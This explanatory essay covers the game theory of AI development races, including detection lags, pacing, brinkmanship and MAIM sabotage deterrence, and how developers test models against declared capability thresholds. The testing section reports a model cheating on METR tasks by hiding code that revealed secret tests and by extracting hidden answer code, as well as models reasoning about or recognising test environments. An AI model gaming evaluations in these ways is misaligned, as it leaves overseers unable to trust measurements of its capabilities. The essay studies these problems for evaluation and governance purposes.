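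The critical lag depends heavily on the firms' patience. It falls to five years if they discount future profits at 30% a year instead of 10%. If the hazard rate doubles, the critical lag rises to 35 years, because continuing a more dangerous race is worth less to the firms. Even when the actual lag exceeds the critical lag, stopping together immediately is still an equilibrium, so a long lag makes an endless race possible but not inevitable.

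### The advantage of stopping second

If detection is faster than the critical rate, the firms in this example always stop eventually. But each would rather stop second, because it can then advance a little further before learning that the other has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition.

A firm gains little by holding out when detection is fast. With an average detection lag of 0.1 years, stopping second is worth about 0.6 years' profit more than stopping first. While neither firm stops, each loses value equal to about 7.5 years' profit per year of delay. After about a month, each has lost as much as it could gain by stopping second.

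Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the frontier's expected overshoot is at most of the same order as the lag. The overshoot is how far the frontier passes the ceiling that holds when firms see each other immediately. In the example, the bound applies only if the average lag is below about 20 days, and it approaches 15 times the lag as the lag shrinks. If news takes 0.01 years on average (just under four days), the bound allows an expected overshoot of about two months of racing, with a chance of disaster of up to 16%. The bound covers even the worst equilibrium, so the firms may stop much sooner.

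An outside evaluator working inside a firm could shorten the lag by promptly reporting that the firm has stopped. A firm that intends to stop first could benefit from admitting an evaluator even if its rival does not, because it needs the rival to see that it has stopped. But stops in this model are permanent, and an evaluator can confirm that a firm has halted a training run but not that the firm will never resume it.

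### A rival that may never stop

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it learns. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

If two firms agree to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Racing on protects it from being left behind by a rival that never stops. If the rival has stopped, racing on prolongs the danger until the firm finds out. Faster detection shortens this period and so makes waiting for confirmation more attractive, which means the firms need more trust in each other to stop together.

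A firm can instead stop first and hope that its rival will follow. This works only if the rival is rational and learns of the stop before a disaster, so faster detection lowers the level of trust needed. The table gives both levels of trust for the example, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
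| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |
| None | No level short of certainty is enough | 4.7% |

These levels divide trust into three zones. When trust is low, below both levels, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. When trust is medium, firms trust each other enough to stop together but not to stop first, and both an immediate joint stop and an endless race are equilibria. When trust is high enough for a firm to stop first, an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust increases. The medium zone disappears when the average lag is shorter than about 13 months.

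### How faster detection can make things worse

Suppose there is an 8.3% chance that a rival is rational (odds of 0.09 to 1). With a four-year lag, stopping together is worth an average of 1.51 years' profit to each firm. Waiting for confirmation is worth 1.42 years' profit, so both firms are willing to stop.

If the lag falls to two years, waiting is worth 1.53, while stopping together is still worth 1.51. Each firm would now rather wait for the other, so a joint stop is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first is not yet worthwhile either, and every equilibrium is an endless race. This change happens when the detection rate reaches about 0.43, which is a lag of 2.3 years.

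Restraint becomes possible again at a detection rate of about 1.79, or a lag of just under seven months. Stopping first is then better than racing forever. The firms still cannot stop at the same moment, because a firm now also loses less by waiting for confirmation. One firm stops first, and the other stops once it learns of this.

The recovery is weak at first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with high trust, the chance of an endless race between two rational firms is at most the square of the ratio of the odds needed to stop first to the actual odds. At actual odds of 0.09, that limit is 90% with a six-month lag and still 30% with no lag. If each firm thought its rival equally likely to be rational or not, the limit would be below 1% with the same six-month lag.

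A firm with 8.3% trust thinks its rival will almost certainly race to disaster whatever the firm itself does. The result therefore matters most when both firms would be willing to stop but each wrongly believes that the other would not. The levels of trust in the table are low because stopping together is worth so much in this example. If the firms discounted future profits at 30% a year, the minimum trust needed to stop first would rise from 4.7% to 11%, even with no lag.

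Placing evaluators in both laboratories could thus make matters worse if the two firms were very suspicious of each other and the evaluators only moderately shortened the lag before each saw what the other was doing. Shortening the lag does harm by letting a firm wait and watch its rival, but it helps by letting the rival see that firm stop. An evaluator in only one laboratory would therefore encourage that firm to stop first. Evaluators might also increase trust, for example by confirming that a company has a working procedure for halting a training run, and more trust never makes restraint harder in this model.

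### Leads built before release

Firms may also hide how far they have advanced. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a lag *L* between developing a model internally and releasing it. Rivals see only released models, and both profits and danger depend only on those models.

Suppose both firms are pacing at speed *g*, and one of them then secretly races at speed 1. By the time its rival sees the first sign of this, the cheat is ahead by

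*L*(1 − *g*).

The rival can respond by racing, but its speed cannot exceed 1, so it can close the gap only if the cheat slows down. A longer lag therefore weakens the threat of a future race as a deterrent.

Whether pacing can survive depends on the same cutoffs as in the version without a lag. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing fails however short the lag is, because either firm would rather race even if it were caught immediately. If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing can survive any lag. If the effective hazard is between the cutoffs and the hazard itself always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing can survive only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum.

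The next table applies their formula to the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 per decade. The hazard is constant above the safety level.

| Hazard above the safety level | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing is impossible |
| 6% a year | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% a year | 2.7 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

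At 7.5% a year and the maximum lag of 2.7 years, a firm that cheated would gain a lead of 0.13 units of capability. As long as both firms then raced, this lead would keep the cheating firm's profits 14% higher than if the firms were level. With a longer lag, the extra profit would outweigh the danger of the race that follows.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. They mention that a third-party "embedded evaluator" such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) could track a company's internal research. Such an evaluator would make pacing possible only if the hazard was between the cutoffs and the lag would otherwise be too long. For example, cutting the lag from two years to six months would make pacing possible at a hazard of 6% a year, but would make no difference at 4% or 12%. The evaluator could not guarantee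 pacing, because mutual racing is a possible outcome at every lag.

The evaluator would have to see models the company had not yet released, because inspecting only released models would leave the lag unchanged. If unreleased models could themselves cause a disaster, contrary to the assumption here, a secret race would endanger the rival before it knew the race had begun. An evaluator would then be useful even if earlier news did not change the firms' willingness to pace.

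### When openness about capability is dangerous

In the models above, rivals watch each other's actions and can respond. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a race in which two states choose their safety levels once and cannot respond. It examines whether the race is safer when states know how capable their rivals are.

Their model adds luck to the one by Armstrong and colleagues, so the state whose capability minus safety is higher does not always win. The parameter *m* measures decisiveness. When *m* is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 65% of the time. As *m* rises without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

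Information about capabilities can have opposite effects. Two states that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete, while two that discover they are close may cut safety sharply to get ahead. If both know they are exactly level, the model's equations give each a safety level of

2 / (*m* × enmity),

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 26% when *m* is 3, 63% when it is 6 and 81% when it is 12.

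Now suppose *m* is 6 and one state is ahead by 1 in capability. The leader chooses complete safety. The laggard still chooses a safety level of only about 0.3, but it wins just 15% of the time, so the overall risk is about 10%.

When each state knows only its own capability, a weak state cuts safety because it expects to be behind, even if its rival is equally weak. A strong state has room to be careful, and it does not know when a rival is close enough to give it reason to cut safety. Private information therefore prevents the worst behavior in close races, but it also leads weak states to take risks in races they might otherwise have given up.

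Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (*m*). Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration sets enmity at 0.9 and μ, the upper limit on capability, at 1.44. With these values, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and riskier when *m* is higher. If *m* is close to zero, the states gain so little from cutting safety that they choose complete safety whether information is public or private.

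The advantage of secrecy does not keep growing as races become more decisive. At the same values of enmity and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the extreme case give a risk of just under 50% with either kind of information. If neither state knew any capability, including its own, the risk would be 20%. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that such ignorance is never more dangerous than private information. But an evaluator could hardly create it, because a developer normally knows something about its own systems.

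### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

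Openness sped up the space race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was close behind in a race it had given little priority, and it launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons program hidden. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

These cases show how information can change the pace of a race, but they are weak evidence about accidents. The United States was ahead in missiles, so it was wrong about its rival's position rather than simply uninformed, as competitors are in the model. South Africa's secrecy avoided a race by hiding the weapons that others wanted to prevent. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not measure how much safety the competitors gave up in either case.

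The atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States and Britain were much more certain that money and effort would produce a bomb. If AI development follows the same course, making companies' capabilities public could reduce risk early on and increase it near the end.

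### What evaluators should disclose

The case for transparency is strongest when it lets competitors check whether a rival is holding back and respond if it isn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could play a different role if states could make agreements and adjust their behavior to each other's. Their warning applies most directly when competitors are already racing and have no agreement that disclosure could help enforce.

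Successful pacing could make that warning more relevant. The pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model end up level with each other, and the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model cut safety the most when they are level. If the agreement then collapsed, each firm would know that even a small sacrifice of safety might put it ahead.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who could limit this danger by choosing carefully what to disclose. Rivals need to know quickly whether a company has stopped or has exceeded an agreed limit. They do not need its training methods or full details of its capabilities, although certifying that a company is at a known limit inevitably reveals roughly how advanced it is. Without an agreement, a detailed public ranking of close competitors could do more harm than good, but evaluators could still report dangerous failures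 to the company or to a government.

Disclosure may help more when one competitor is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing technology or making payments to identify weak laggards and keep them from racing. In their model, a laggard that knows how far behind it is may still cut back on safety, so it may also need something to gain from staying out of the race.

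## Using the danger as a threat

In the models so far, developers approach the catastrophe threshold to gain valuable capabilities, and the danger is a side effect they would remove if they could. But a country may also raise a danger on purpose, to frighten its rival into giving way. This tactic is called brinkmanship, and Thomas Schelling worked out its logic for nuclear crises in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966).

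### A threat that leaves something to chance

If two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war, because the other would destroy it in return. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) describes Schelling's way around this problem. A country can credibly take a step that makes war somewhat more likely, such as sending troops into a disputed area, and leave to chance whether war follows.

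Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even if he doesn't intend it to, so the other has a good reason to row.

This is why Schelling thought of the brink as a slope, where anyone may slip. A person can stand safely at the edge of a cliff and decide whether to jump, so standing there frightens nobody. A sharp edge in the dark would be as frightening as a slope, since nobody could be sure the next step was safe.

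To make a rival do something, a country has to start the danger and keep it going until the rival complies. The risk must therefore build slowly enough for the rival to act in time. A 1% risk of war each week adds up to 10% over ten weeks and 41% over a year. The danger must also end when the rival gives in, or the rival gains nothing by doing so.

### The largest risk worth running

Powell's version of the theory turns on resolve, the largest risk of disaster a country would run if doing so were sure to make its rival give in. If prevailing is worth *w*, giving in costs *s* and a disaster costs *d*, resolve is

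(*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

Suppose *w* is 20, *s* is 10 and *d* is 280. Resolve is then 30/300, or 10%. At a 10% risk of disaster, the country expects 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 280 = −10, the same as it would get by giving in. A rival with the same *w* and *s* but a *d* of 580 has a resolve of 5%.

If both countries know these figures, there is no crisis. The rival knows the first country will outlast it, so it gives in before either has run any risk. The same happens if they know only which of them has more resolve. A crisis can arise only when neither is sure which has more resolve, so that each can hope the other will back down first.

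The choice in a single round shows how this hope works. Each country can give in now or accept one more slice of risk. If no disaster follows, its rival may give in. If the rival does not, the country gives in itself. With a 2% slice, the first country risks losing 270 more than it would by giving in now, an expected cost of 5.4. It stands to gain 30 if the rival yields, so holding on is worthwhile when

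0.98 × 30 × (chance that the rival yields) > 5.4,

which means a chance above 18%. The next table gives the chance each country would need for slices of different sizes.

| Added risk of disaster | Country with 10% resolve | Country with 5% resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 19% |
| 2% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 47% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | Never worthwhile |

This calculation leaves out risks the countries have already survived. If the first country keeps thinking its rival is fairly likely to yield next time, it can accept six 2% risks in a row. Together they carry an 11% risk, more than it would have accepted at the start for certain victory.

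### Bidding with risk

In Powell's full model, each country decides how high it will let the risk go, based on its own resolve and its guess about the other's. He compares this to an auction in which everyone pays the second-highest bid. If one country is willing to go to 4% and the other to 3%, the second country gives in at 3%, and both have run a 3% risk.

Countries in this auction bid cautiously. In Powell's main example, each thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. Under his formula, a country whose own resolve is 10% would give in once the risk reached about 2.5%. On average it would run a risk of about 1.5%, because its rival would often give in sooner.

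Powell also mentions a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that resembles one of Polborn's. If crises become dangerous more quickly, countries drop out sooner and end up running the same risk as before. Limiting the damage from a disaster, however, raises a country's resolve. If the first country could halve its loss from a disaster to 140, its resolve would rise from 10% to 19%. Powell concludes that unless an American missile defense were extremely effective, it would probably raise the chance of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because the country would press harder in a crisis.

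The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard example. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, leading officials believed that war could come without anyone coldly deciding on it. They accepted some risk of war and used it to pressure the Soviet Union. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a numerical model whose results suggest that the crisis came very close to the brink.

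In the basic theory, the contest is one of resolve, and military strength matters only through the damage it can do. But Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that the country with more resolve may not prevail, and that greater resolve can even make a country less likely to prevail. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 52 pairings of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. It also found some support for the importance of political stakes. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, accepts that the standard theory leaves out the military balance largely by assumption. In his revised model, challengers face a trade-off between power and risk, and use less force when the defender is likely to have more resolve.

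### Whether an AI developer could do the same

Powell suggests that brinkmanship can apply when both sides consider some outcome worse than giving in and can raise its risk without making it certain. A race toward an unknown catastrophe threshold seems to meet both conditions. For example, a developer could demand a joint slowdown and keep advancing until its rival agreed.

However, only the leading developer could use this threat, because a developer that is behind adds no danger by advancing until it overtakes the leader. A trailing developer could instead frighten the leader by using its systems recklessly, but only if a less capable system could also cause the disaster.

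The leader would have trouble convincing its rival that conceding would end the danger. A country that sends troops toward a border during a crisis usually does not want to keep risking war. But an AI developer earns more with each step, so its rival may suspect that it would keep advancing even after a concession. If the leader has already crossed the threshold without noticing, stopping alone cannot lower the risk.

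The rival must also believe in the danger. Both governments in 1962 knew what a nuclear war would do, whereas AI developers disagree about whether a catastrophe threshold is within reach. Suppose one country thinks the next step carries a 2% risk and its rival thinks the risk is 0.2%. The rival can keep going much longer before backing down, even if it values victory no more highly. Brinkmanship with AI would therefore favor whoever took the danger least seriously, and a rival that saw no danger would see only a competitor getting ahead and try to catch up.

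It's also unclear what the concession would be. The Soviet Union could end the Cuban crisis by removing its missiles. In an AI race, the obvious demand is that the rival stop competing, which may mean giving up the whole prize. A rival that would lose more by giving in has more resolve. In the example, if the second country lost 50 instead of 10 by giving in, its resolve would rise from 5% to 12%, and it would outlast the first.

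The closest parallel in the race models is the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm that breaks away sets off a dangerous race. But that threat adds no risk while both firms comply. Carrying it out is a deliberate choice that serves each firm's interests, so neither firm has to create extra risk to make the other believe it.

### A rival's tolerance as the limit

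A country that cannot win the race may still be able to stop the leader by attacking its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The leader then has to stop before its rivals would attack, wherever the catastrophe threshold may be.

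Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states would have a strong incentive to do this anyway. A country with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and those rivals could not rely on its promise not to. The country's AI project would also be hard to protect. Data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

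Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and end with the destruction of data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction but works differently. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, while sabotage is meant to stop the rival from ever getting what it wants. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, which takes up Tan's idea of a "suicide region", argues that the advantage of being first destroys deterrence, and that each side will launch an unsafe system to stop the other from deploying one. A winner might indeed be beyond punishment, but MAIM offers an answer to this argument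 because sabotage happens before anyone has won. The threat of sabotage does give the leader a different reason to hurry, since a project that finishes early enough may escape attack.

A rival's tolerance is also an unreliable guide to the catastrophe threshold. States that fear domination will attack a project that is pulling far ahead, even if it is perfectly safe. But two countries could advance side by side, with neither close to dominating the other, and cross the threshold without provoking an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reduce this mismatch by drawing their red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They would deter it because they think it could both produce a sudden lead and leave nobody in control of the result.

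### How clear the red line must be

Several critics object that MAIM has no clear line whose crossing would provoke sabotage. David Abecassis argues that even recursion would be a poor line, because it might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this would take months or years. If it were faster, they say, states could agree on an earlier line and support it with inspections.

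They also maintain that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test the limit.

The stopping rule for uncertain thresholds shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose the leading country gains 2 from each unit of capability and loses a further 60 if its rival sabotages the project. If the leading country knows that the rival will attack at 80, it stops there. If the attack could come anywhere from 50 to 110, it still plans to go to 80 but has a 50% chance of provoking an attack on the way. If it faced the same uncertainty but would lose 150 from an attack, it would stop at 50 and take no risk. Vagueness makes a country more careful when the penalty is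 very large, as in the nuclear example, but leads to attacks that a clear line would have avoided when the penalty is moderate.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the penalty is large enough. A country that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project just as it would through sabotage, so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even when it fails to deter. Gradual escalation would push the leader toward less risky methods, and protecting the project would use up money and time the leader could have spent on research. A leader that protected its project anyway would reveal how determined it was, and its rivals could then consider "sober next steps". That last stage is the most dangerous, because once the project can withstand cyberattacks, its rivals must either use physical force or do nothing.

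### Striking the wrong project

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will often misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centers fairly well, but better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, having spent far less than American companies did on comparable systems. The United States might also see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack.

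The more a state fears a rival's dominance, the more likely such mistakes become. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival achieved dominance, and would lose 20 through retaliation and escalation if it launched an attack that was sure to stop the rival's project. It should attack once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is about to succeed. At that threshold, four attacks in five would hit a project that was not about to succeed. If the state would lose 1,000 from the rival's dominance, it should attack at 2%, and 49 attacks in 50 would be mistaken.

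Spying could reduce these errors, but an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. Each side may also spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. Whether they are right depends on what states would do without a policy of sabotage. If states would prepare attacks anyway, agreed steps of escalation and regular talks can only help. But if states would otherwise respond to alarming intelligence by speeding up their own research, an intelligence error that would have intensified the race could start a war under the policy.

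The two sides are closer on what to do next. AI Frontiers calls for better measures of progress and clear thresholds for action. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to verify where chips are and inspect data centers with the help of AI. They think states would need a strong reason to accept such inspections, and that the threat of sabotage could be one.

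## Locating the threshold by testing

Pacing, deterrence and a deliberate early stop all require someone to judge how close the frontier is to danger. No test can measure the distance to the catastrophe threshold directly, because only a catastrophe would prove that a developer had crossed it. Developers instead test whether their models have reached declared thresholds, which are capability levels that they set in advance and that call for stronger safeguards or a halt.

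### From a feared harm to a score

Testing for a threshold starts with a description of a harmful capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

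Testers can't let a model attack real banks and power grids, so they choose proxy tasks that need similar skills. They give the model good tools, clear instructions and enough computing time to try to draw out its best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. They then compare the results with the declared threshold, which takes judgment because no number of solved exercises corresponds exactly to "many" well-defended systems.

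The most widely quoted general measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled people to do most of them so it can measure how long they take. It adjusts the model's tools on a small set of practice tasks, runs the model six times on each of the others, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

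A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50% horizon. With a horizon of 16 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks and 10% of the time on 144-hour tasks. An employer might care most about the 80% figure. For a dangerous capability the 10% figure could matter more, because an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

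### Why "no" is harder to establish than "yes"

One success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers did not draw it out. Even if a model fails 20 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer can therefore reach a stage where it can't show whether a model has crossed a declared threshold.

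On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The flaws were already public, so the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

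These results are strong evidence of a dangerous skill but weaker evidence that it extends to "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes expert trials on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, designed the new test and judged the result. But if the threshold is meant to trigger precautions, waiting for proof against many systems would defeat its purpose.

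### Tests that run out of hard tasks

To place a model on a scale, testers need some tasks it can do and some it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of finding both with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The estimate was 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In 2025, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for a less capable model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an upper bound of just under 6 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

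The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem with its cyber tests. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six of its standard tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed a limit on how much computing the model could use.

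A perfect score on six tasks is weaker evidence of a model's ability than it seems. If the six were a random sample, a model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of passing all six. The score also sets no upper limit on what the model could do with harder tasks, and a developer approaching a declared threshold needs that limit most.

Developers then have to rely on other evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Earlier that year, METR reviewed the February edition in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk.

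### One model, three horizons

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

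| How METR scores a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

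How to score a model that steals an answer depends partly on the danger being tested for. Counting the theft as a success would exaggerate the model's research ability, because the model has not done the research the task was meant to represent. But stealing the answer does demonstrate skill at exploiting weaknesses in software, which bears directly on a cyber threshold.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment may well have been correct, but relying on the trend would be least reliable for a model that departed from it.

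### Ability the tests miss

To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits models in its standard cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In its more realistic exercises, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably improve with more. The standard figures are therefore useful for measuring the pace of progress, but they are poor estimates of the most a model can do.

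A model can also improve without a new release. In "The Last Ones", an AISI exercise, the model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. An updated version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. At a three-in-ten success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, although in a real attack the early failures might alert the defenders.

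Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

Some critics think the larger error is that tests overstate what AI systems can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human comparison times come from a small and biased sample. Computers score the tasks, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none require dealing with other people or AI agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on such tests with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts suggest, and that the gap is growing.

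METR accepts much of this. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire who doesn't yet know the project. A 40-hour horizon would therefore not mean that a model could do what an experienced researcher does in a week.

The objection is weaker for hacking. Finding a flaw in a program is often a self-contained task, and the attacker learns at once whether the attack works. But AISI's exercises use small, undefended networks that the model can already access at the start. Success in them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

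### Progress between tests

Test results go out of date as development continues, so developers need to know how fast capability is growing. Estimates of that rate have changed considerably. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

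Over six months, an eight-month doubling time implies 68% growth and a 4.7-month doubling time 142%. A developer that scheduled its next test using the older eight-month figure could find its model well beyond the level it had prepared for.

METR has dealt with the gaps between full tests by judging future models in advance. After testing GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded that small further improvements were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived, METR checked that the model was on trend and had not changed in any way that mattered for the risk. This saves work, but it depends on improvements staying small.

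### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's declared threshold for AI research is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August 2026, Anthropic did not think its models had reached this threshold.

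METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's central result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that, allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times.

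The threshold of 2 lies inside both ranges, so people who read the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. In a filing for its stock market listing from the same week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

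The choice of proxy matters a great deal, because a threshold based on employees' estimates of their own productivity would have been crossed long before one based on the benchmark index. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the index showed progress at less than twice the earlier speed. Both could be roughly right, because people may speed up the parts of their work that AI does well while other parts still hold them back.

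The results also depend on which models the testers see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi notes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The sustained acceleration became clear once METR included three models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi also reports that the estimate of this acceleration rose within a few weeks, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one Anthropic model to about 1.7 in the documentation for another and 1.9 in METR's study.

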